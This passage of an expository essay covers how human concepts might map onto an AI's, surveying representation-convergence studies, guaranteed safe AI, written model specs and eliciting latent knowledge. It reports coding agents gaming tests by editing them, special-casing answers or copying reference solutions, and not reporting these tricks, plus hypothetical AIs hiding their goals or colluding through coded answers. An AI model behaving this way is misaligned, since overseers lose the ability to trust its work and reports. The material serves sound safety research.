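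By the theorem, De Blanc's temperature-seeking agent can keep its goal if temperature is a natural latent over chunks of gas. Any new model that makes the same predictions about those chunks, and explains how they are related, must then determine the temperature too, even if it has no place for the atoms used to define the goal. A goal like "keep people free" would need a separate argument.

### Which concepts might converge

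Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true, but he argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if it failed badly, this would undermine much more than instruction-following. Researchers who looked inside the AI would find only rough correlations that broke down in new situations, even with better tools. The AI could also work out that its goals were bound to diverge from people's, which would give it a reason to hide its goals until people could no longer interfere.

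He admits that this story is oversimplified. In the more realistic version, human concepts can be translated into the AI's internal language, but the translations are extremely long. People would then have to be very precise to give the AI the right translation, and small errors would matter once the AI started changing the world on a large scale.

Corrigibility might be an exception. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. If corrigibility were a simple enough concept, it might translate faithfully even into a very alien ontology. Wentworth lists this as one of Yudkowsky's hopes.

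Yudkowsky's reply gives little support to that hope, because he puts corrigibility, like human values, among the concepts least likely to match. He calls such concepts reflective, meaning their boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as on the environment. Concepts about possible actions fall between these and purely predictive ones like "electron". An AI that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

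Several people objected that humans are part of the environment too. An AI that predicts people well needs some idea of what they find difficult and what they are trying to achieve. One commenter argued that he could, in principle, learn what an alien species values without the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. This seems right for a concept like "easy for humans to understand", because exam results, reading times and students' questions all provide separate evidence about it. It is less convincing for values, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a reward function R from its negative, −R.

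The line between reflective concepts and other concepts isn't sharp either. One commenter gave "marriage" as an example of a non-reflective concept. Another replied that after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. An AI could easily learn both meanings, but the intended meaning in an instruction depends on who gives it, and a better model of the world doesn't determine which meaning to use.

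Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement came from his other worry, about whether machine learning can point an AI at a chosen target. Wentworth doubted this, because he also doesn't expect ordinary training to point an AI at a chosen target. He has more hope for other methods, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and changing what it searches for.

### Evidence from neural networks

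Much of the evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts comes from comparing neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model represents each image as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For every image, they found the ten other images that the vision model places nearest to it and the ten other captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two models share. This overlap was higher for more capable language models.

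*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. Several other papers from 2026 are more sceptical.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models might get inflated similarity scores. Measures that compare whole representations at once give positive scores even to unrelated ones, and this effect grows as models use more numbers to represent each input. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer went with their images, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above this chance level.

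The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on linear CKA, a global measure of similarity, but left it near 0.85 on neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The researchers linked all the samples in each model's representation into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This score also generally rose with the models' capacity, but the trend flattened as the researchers required closer agreement about distances. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about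 88% of the shared links join a sample to its nearest neighbour. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same agreement as neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues also found that subtracting the chance level can remove a real trend, because the chance level of a best match among layers depends on properties of the individual models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the best match, the corrected global measure kept the direction of its trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems fair to both sides.

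*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the neighbour evidence. It tested models with far more images and captions to choose neighbours from, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 samples to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick another car as the nearest neighbour of a car because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

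Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, so the original test mainly showed agreement about broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of the larger collections, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues so attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, since a fixed number of neighbours lie closer together in a larger collection. But in the same large collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Fine-grained agreement is therefore possible, but there is little of it between these vision models and language models.

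Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, even though the captions went up to 500. At that point, agreement measured by CKA, which mostly reflects coarse structure, was 83–92% of that between two vision models. On a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, it was only 51–58%.

More capable language models may not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 of them. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend that the 2024 results suggested. The trend partly continued on two other benchmarks, which are closer to plain language prediction.

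Translation may still be possible when overlap is low. Two libraries could hold the same books, one arranged by author and the other by size. A book would have different neighbours in each, but a catalogue could still give its place in both. Without a catalogue, someone would have to match the books using only the structure of each collection. Researchers have matched images with text in a similar way, without any examples of correct pairs, but Koepke and colleagues note that the results come from restricted settings, such as sets of pictures with only 100 categories.

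High overlap doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept if they have no account of what fixes a representation's content. The vault's owner needs a model that distinguishes a diamond from an excellent fake in circumstances nobody has tested, so agreeing with the model that both are jewels would be of little use.

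The networks in these studies also learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain why the models agree on broad categories. If so, the agreement is good news for people who work with models trained on such data, but weak evidence that an alien, or an AI trained very differently, would have our concepts. Most of the test images show things like cars and animals, where Yudkowsky would expect a fair match anyway, and photographs can't show abstract concepts like corrigibility.

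## Written and formal specifications

If we can't be sure that an AI shares our concepts, we could write our own model of the world and check the AI's plans against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that do this. The AI's concepts then don't have to resemble ours, because nobody has to find a concept such as "diamond" inside the AI.

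### How the guarantee works

A guaranteed safe system combines an AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is separate from the AI and describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would do to the world. The safety specification uses the world model's variables to define which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI's output against both and produces a proof certificate that other people can check. The certificate may show that the output always meets the specification in the world model, or only that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

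For the vault, engineers would write a model of the building, its motors and what a burglar might do. The specification might be that the object on the pedestal stays within a one-metre cube until morning. The AI would submit a plan and a proof that the plan achieves this in the engineers' model, and a small program called a gatekeeper would check the proof before passing the plan to the motors. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one. The owner doesn't have to understand the AI, the plan or the proof. Fooling the camera no longer helps, because the specification is about where the object is.

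People still rely on human concepts when they decide what to forbid and which variables stand for which things in the building. If a thief swapped the diamond for a fake last week, the system will guard the fake. If the engineers forgot about the sewer under the floor, the diamond can disappear even if the proof is flawless. So there is still an explicit mapping, but it is between the variables people wrote down and the world, rather than between human concepts and the AI's.

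How much this helps depends on whether people write the specification and world model or a neural network learns them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 4, the specification is written in logic but uses neural networks to connect some human concepts to physical states. This brings back the original translation problem. For example, a network meant to decide whether "a person is injured" may have learned to detect people lying down. A similar problem arises when the world model is a trained black-box simulator, because it is the same kind of model as the predictor in the vault example.

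### Getting by with a rough model

A world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps many things that couldn't. Suppose an AI controls the heater on a tank of chemicals that must stay below 50°C. The engineers don't know how fast the tank heats up, but they are confident that it never gains more than 2°C a minute. If their model allows every rate up to that limit, whatever they prove about the temperature in the model also holds for the tank.

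Suppose each real state x has a counterpart a(x) in the model. The model is sound if, whenever the real system can move from x to x′, the model can move from a(x) to a(x′). Any path the real system takes then has a matching path in the model, so if no path in the model reaches a forbidden state, the real system never reaches a state whose counterpart is forbidden. But this protects people only if every real state they want to avoid has a forbidden counterpart. Soundness doesn't guarantee that, so someone must still translate what people want to avoid into forbidden states of the model.

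The specification also doesn't have to rank every outcome. A reach-avoid specification only names some states to reach, such as a finished batch, and some to avoid, such as any temperature of 50°C or more. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. The vault's original search procedure, by contrast, always selected for a higher score.

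A backup controller reduces the burden further. Suppose a simple backup turns off the heater and starts a cooling pump, after which the temperature rises by at most 3°C. Any temperature below 47°C is then recoverable. Once a minute, a checker calculates whether the AI's next setting could take the tank to 47°C before the next check. At 44°C the tank could reach only 46°C, so the AI stays in control. At 46°C it could reach 48°C, so the backup takes over and the tank peaks at 49°C at most. Nobody has to prove that the AI's heating schedule is good, or even that the AI would keep the tank safe by itself.

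Engineers can also limit how far ahead a guarantee extends. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand. It is also about 37% for a hundred ten-step plans run in a row, unless something improves between them. Short horizons help because, between plans, people or runtime monitors can compare the model with what happened and stop if the two don't match.

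I would be misleading to call the tank free of translation, but it needs very little.

Only the concept of temperature has to match, and thermometers in different parts of a well-stirred tank will give the same reading. A safety margin allows for small errors, and the backup acts while there is still time. However, a thermometer next to a cold inlet could miss a hot spot, and somebody first had to know why 50°C was dangerous.

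### When the requirement is about people

"Do not manipulate people" is much harder to specify. A con artist and a good doctor may both talk someone into an expensive operation, with the same effect on the person's plans and bank balance. The difference is whether the speaker gave good reasons and whether the speaker hid anything, so the world model would need variables for both.

Over-approximation doesn't help much here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list the ways each person might behave, so that the verifier can check a plan against all of them. This could work for pedestrians near a self-driving car, since there is a limit to how fast they can run. But a sentence might lead someone to do almost anything. If the model allows every possible reaction, the verifier can't approve even a weather forecast. If it allows fewer, the guarantee depends on a theory of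 psychology that nobody has. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI concede that it isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended.

One proposal for limiting an AI's ability to manipulate its operators is for the gatekeeper to accept a solution only with a proof that it is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice can carry at most one bit of hidden information. If k solutions would pass, the limit is log₂(k + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a timetable with a million acceptable versions. This limits manipulation without defining it. However, a plan can also influence people when someone carries it out. One suggested rule is that the system may affect people's minds only by achieving the goals they agreed on, but critics reply that this still allows indirect manipulation.

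### Harm as a crossed boundary

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that boundaries could help define harm more generally. Cells have membranes, people have skin, and a lot of harm involves crossing such a boundary without permission. David Dalrymple has also hoped to use boundaries in formal specifications, since they may be easier to describe than human values as a whole.

The mathematics uses an idea called a Markov blanket. Let V be the inside of a system, B its boundary and E its environment, with t marking the time. If the environment affects the inside only through the boundary, then

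I(Vₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Bₜ) = 0.

The condition holds if, once you know the current state of the inside and the boundary, knowing the state of the environment doesn't help you predict the inside a moment later. Suppose the vault's boundary consists of its doors and walls. A thief tunnelling up through the floor breaks the condition, because his position in the tunnel helps predict what will happen inside even though the doors and walls haven't changed.

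But a manipulative message can satisfy the condition, because it enters through a person's eyes and ears just as an honest one does. A surgeon cuts through skin with permission, and "permission" is another human concept. Tumours, companies and burglars' vans also have boundaries, so someone still has to say which boundaries matter and who may consent to crossing them. Specifying this still requires translation, though it might be easier than defining harm, especially if an alien mind would recognise the same boundaries.

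### The gap between the model and the world

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that using a world model only shifts the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also points out that even small language models have far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. This second objection doesn't apply to the gatekeeper, which checks the AI's outputs, not its weights.

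His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He thinks such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics note that a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Defenders reply that the machine needs to prove only that the sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board, which is much simpler. The proof then involves almost no biology, but the board's decisions involve a great deal, so safety now depends largely on the list, which the proof assumes is correct. This may still be worthwhile, because the board can examine each sequence in advance. Another suggestion is to reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. This is an over-approximation, so it would block some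 useful gene therapies. It would also miss sequences that do harm in other ways.

Critics also ask why we don't already have such guarantees for ordinary machines if they are practical. Engineers used formal tools to look for design errors in the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either.

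Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Most approaches also need some formal statement of what the system should do, so they have the same gap between what people intend and what they specify. This is a good reply to someone who prefers another of those approaches, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that safety can be "guaranteed", because the gap is still there.

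Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, the AI's model might be accurate but unreadable, and the guarantee works best with a model that people can audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

### What ARIA is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. That consensus now looks less likely to come in time, and AI has advanced faster than the programme's founders expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building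 tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he expects ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

ARIA has also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann, who now directs the programme, still hopes to extend it to energy grids and medical devices later. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

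Software is a sensible place to start because programs are already formal objects. When an AI translates a program from one language to another, the specification can require the new program to behave like the old one. Nobody has to formalise what the program is for, but the new version will keep any mistakes in the old one's behaviour. A proof covers every case, whereas tests, the usual substitute for a formal statement of intent, cover only some. Formally verified components have survived sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which shows that security depends heavily on what the formal model leaves out.

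Proofs are getting easier to produce. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that success at automatically verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in one year. When AI systems had to write the code as well as verify it, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people express what they want, including what they know but find hard to put into words, and that search for surprising cases a specification would allow. These tools could reduce the dependence on shared concepts by exposing errors early, but people would still have to judge which of the surprising cases are acceptable.

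### Specifications in ordinary language

Chatbots deal with too many subjects for anyone to write a formal specification, so AI companies write documents in ordinary language. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic's, published in January 2026, has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the company's reasons and leaves the model to use its judgement. In one common training method, a language model judges answers against such a document, and its judgements become part of the training signal. The model's reading of the text is therefore what links human concepts to the model's own.

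Specifications written in natural language have a large advantage over formal logic. Language models are trained on many human sentences that use words like "honest", so nobody has to build the mapping from those words to the model's concepts from scratch. But a written specification can still be ambiguous, even to a reader who knows the language well.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often this happens. They took 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Together with versions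 in which the user clearly favours one of the two values, this produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which they analysed about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of these scores measured disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, or about 73%. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, or about 23%.

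The researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also don't directly measure how ambiguous any one document is, because different companies train their models on different documents. The five OpenAI models provide a better test of ambiguity, because OpenAI trains all of them to follow its Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues asked three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to judge whether the five models' answers complied with the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict.

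All five answers failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Five very different answers should have more chances to satisfy a clear document, so if all five fail, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For example, if a request could serve either legitimate research or something dangerous, helping may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions".

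Agreement between the three judges is the most direct measure of how open the text is to interpretation, because they read the same document and the same answers. Across 5,000 answers, the Anthropic judge flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, while the other two flagged about 36% each. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% if they had flagged answers at random at the same overall rate. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

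In one case where the judges disagreed, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. The OpenAI judge accepted it because everything in it was accurate, but the Anthropic judge objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. Neither judge seems to have an alien concept of accuracy, and two people could easily disagree in the same way. We would need to know how often human judges disagree about the same answers to separate vague wording from mismatched concepts.

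Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. This method would catch some errors before they matter, but only where models disagree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec includes the principle that no topic is off limits. A search for disagreement among those models would have missed this conflict with the spec.

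## Sensors, and asking the model what lies behind them

People can define success by a measurement instead of writing down what they want. The vault's owner could put a scale under the pedestal and have the AI keep its reading at two grams until morning. The AI then needs no concept of a diamond or a thief, because it only has to predict a number on a display, which any useful predictor can do.

The owner still uses her concept of a diamond when she chooses the instrument. She chose a scale and a reading of two grams because, in her experience, the scale reads two grams when the diamond is on the pedestal and zero when it isn't. The AI never learns this, and two grams of glass would fully meet its goal.

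A measurement is reliable only while the reading matches the fact, and a search for plans that produce good readings can find some where it doesn't, even if the instrument works properly. Suppose the AI considers a million plans for protecting a diamond that sits on a scale. Against an amateur thief, 1,000 of them keep the diamond safe, and another 10 get the right reading by tricking the scale. If the AI picks at random among the plans with the right reading, the diamond is safe about 99% of the time. Against a professional, perhaps only 10 plans keep it safe, while the same 10 tricks still work, so the chance falls to 50%. Against a thief whom no plan can stop, every plan with the right reading is a trick. The scale is equally good in all three cases, and only the difficulty of protecting the diamond changes.

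Adding sensors makes successful tricks rarer. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many cameras watching one another, but they don't want to rely on this because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. And if the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system, she is already in a dangerous position.

### Software tests as sensors

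Much of the current evidence about this comes from programming. AI agents write more code than anyone can read, so programmers run a set of tests and accept code that passes. The tests serve as a sensor for whether the program does what the programmer asked.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created the equivalent of a thief whom no plan can stop. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, one changed test requires a function that checks for prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. Correct code fails this test, so an agent that passes must have violated the instructions. It might edit the test, or add a line to its code that gives the wrong answer for 7 alone.

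The main instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to tailor their code to it. When researchers changed a single expected value, OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the impossible tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems.

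Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on LiveCodeBench problems whose tests contradicted one another. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks, because tests also help with honest programming. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a human also reduced cheating by some models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

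Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) introduces 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicts the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 combined attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120. But in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which reran the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so none of these rates should be treated as a fixed trait of a model. On 60 of Ghosh's tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times by default, 8 times when given a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and once when given a notice not to write special cases for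 the tests.

These agents mostly seem to understand the task. In 97% of the 467 cheating attempts that Ozer and Nti examined, two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the instructions in its reasoning. But the instructions didn't make clear which took priority, because they asked for code that followed the specification and also said that the code had to pass every test to be accepted. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Much of the cheating therefore depended on doubt about whether the goal was the reading, in this case the test results, or what it was supposed to measure.

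Agents also cheat on tasks they could do honestly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited runs that had passed SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks. They confirmed cheating in 24% of the matched tasks passed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 73% of those passed by the later Fable 5. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The set-ups weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Agents often found the reference solution in the project's record of past changes. Blocking one route to protected information sometimes left another open, so Luo and colleagues tested their repairs by running fresh attempts as well as replaying the old trick.

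Extra tests that the agent never sees can catch some of this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tests of single features and held back tests that combined those features. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but one had built a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by roughly 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, or pursuing a score at the expense of its purpose. But agents that aren't reward hacking also write code with bugs, which may partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps. Hidden tests are also still sensors, so someone has to decide what they should check.

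### Two reporters with the same training score

Another option is to ask the AI what it did. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their tricks while they were working, but when Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent admitted the trick in all 55 cases of cheating. Ozer and Nti's agents also had to submit reports, but only 30% of the reports that followed cheating explained the conflict clearly, and none of Gemini's did. A better source of answers wouldn't depend on what an agent is inclined to report.

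Christiano and colleagues consider attaching such a source, which they call a reporter, to the vault's predictor. The reporter can read the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that they can follow everything that happens and label the right answers. They hope the reporter will still give true answers when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

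Suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. The predictor takes the actions *a* and the start of the footage and works out probabilities for all its variables. Call the result *z*. From *z* it derives the full footage, *v*. At least two very different reporters could then answer a question *q*:

- The direct translator uses a function T that converts the predictor's variables into the person's variables. Its answer is answer(*q*, T(*z*)).
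- The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage. It works out H(*a*, *v*), which is what a person would believe after seeing them, and its answer is answer(*q*, H(*a*, *v*)).

The people who label the training data see only *a* and *v*, so their labels are answer(*q*, H(*a*, *v*)). The human simulator therefore matches every label in training. The direct translator does too if people label every case correctly. If they mislabel ten cases in a thousand, the direct translator is marked wrong on those ten, while the simulator copies the mistakes and scores better.

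The two reporters disagree when the footage would mislead a person, and the training data omits those cases because people can't label them reliably. If the search procedure then looks for plans that get good answers from a human simulator, the owner again rewards plans that produce misleading footage.

This failure can happen even when the model has human concepts. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, for instance because it can predict how people would use the words in almost any imagined case. A human simulator must understand very well what people mean by "diamond", because it has to work out when they would believe one is there. A model with this understanding can still give false answers if training connects its answers to people's beliefs about diamonds instead of to diamonds.

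### Richer data

One remedy is to train on cases that would fool an observer but where someone knows the true answer. For example, a trusted operator could tamper with the camera and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

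AI assistants could teach people the physics first. Christiano and colleagues are willing to assume that these assistants are honest, but gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, may need less computing power to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science does. For example, it might take far less computing power to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why. A reporter could then imitate people who had been taught as much as the available computing power allowed, and still fail on whatever else the predictor had learned. People could instead adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might have no variable for "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to label where the diamond is.

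### Penalties and prizes

If both reporters fit the data, training could still favour one of them for being simpler. The direct translator looks simpler, because it only has to find some human concepts inside the predictor, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the size of that model is fixed, whereas the translation may keep getting longer as the predictor grows, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. To count the people in a room, for example, a direct translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people.

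Whether a real predictor reaches that point depends partly on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. If the predictor has a variable close to "person", the translation is short and a penalty on complexity should favour it. If it has no such variable, the penalty may select the wrong reporter. With this method, nobody has to write the mapping by hand, but it still relies on the model having concepts fairly close to ours.

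A penalty on computing time is more promising. The simulator has to infer from the footage what a person would believe, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. The direct translator's advantage could even grow as the predictor improves. But it could disappear if the training questions need only easy reasoning, because the simulator then needs little computation while the direct translator may have to search through trillions of variables. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would favour the direct translator, and they left this for further research.

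They also considered penalising reporters that use facts the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage after the events that explain it, so the penalty should disadvantage a human simulator. But a robber might first rig the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, then steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the rigging succeeds, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe and answer "yes" before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

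These are all worst-case arguments, so they don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of them that starts from two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers. So perhaps training should reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

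A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a program makes random-looking choices. It uses the seed to pick one of the worlds that a person would think consistent with the footage, then describes that world. Each answer looks reasonable, but the world it describes needn't be the one the predictor inferred. As with the wrong codebook, the answers contain a lot of information about the predictor's state but mislead anyone who reads them as English.

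Other entrants wanted to reward only *useful* answers. In the most common version, a second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state from them. However, the two AIs could develop a code. A reporter can convey a lot through its choice of phrasing, or through arbitrary answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Removing variations in phrasing and requiring consistent answers would make such a code harder to use, and the centre awarded prizes to proposals that only a more pessimistic counterexample could defeat.

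Sam Marks proposed requiring answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. Very little changes between the last two attempts, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes. The rule would then penalise the direct translator as well.

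### Would a complete solution prove too much?

There is also a more general argument against finding the translation automatically from a finite set of labelled cases. Suppose an algorithm takes a predictor and some easy cases that people have labelled, and returns a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and that outputs "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. Because every "yes" is correct, people can add the new case to their data and run the algorithm again. If they could keep doing this, they would build an extremely powerful judge of the concept from a few easy examples.

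The easy cases may not contain enough information for this. If an operation turned a pet dog into its mirror image, the dog would look healthy but starve, because its reversed biology would be incompatible with all the food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. To determine that mirroring matters for "the dog is healthy" but not for "the diamond is in the vault", the algorithm would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds. If the easy cases don't contain that information, the algorithm can't create it, by the data processing inequality.

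This argument does not prove impossibility, because the repetition works only if the second guarantee holds for every set of labelled cases, however large the set grows. A less ambitious reporter could answer cases slightly harder than the easy ones and decline to answer the rest. That might be enough for the owner, because her search procedure could avoid the strange cases and choose plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The two concepts would then have to match only over a narrower range of situations.

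### Translators that exist

In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues tested how often the truth can be recovered from real networks. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could usually find the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers could score the probes only because they already knew the right answers.

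A probe usually answers one kind of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, the numbers that it computes on the way from its input to its output. The oracle's prompt contains some placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation **v** from the other model, rescale it to match the length of the oracle's own activation **h**, and add the two:

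**h′** = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖.

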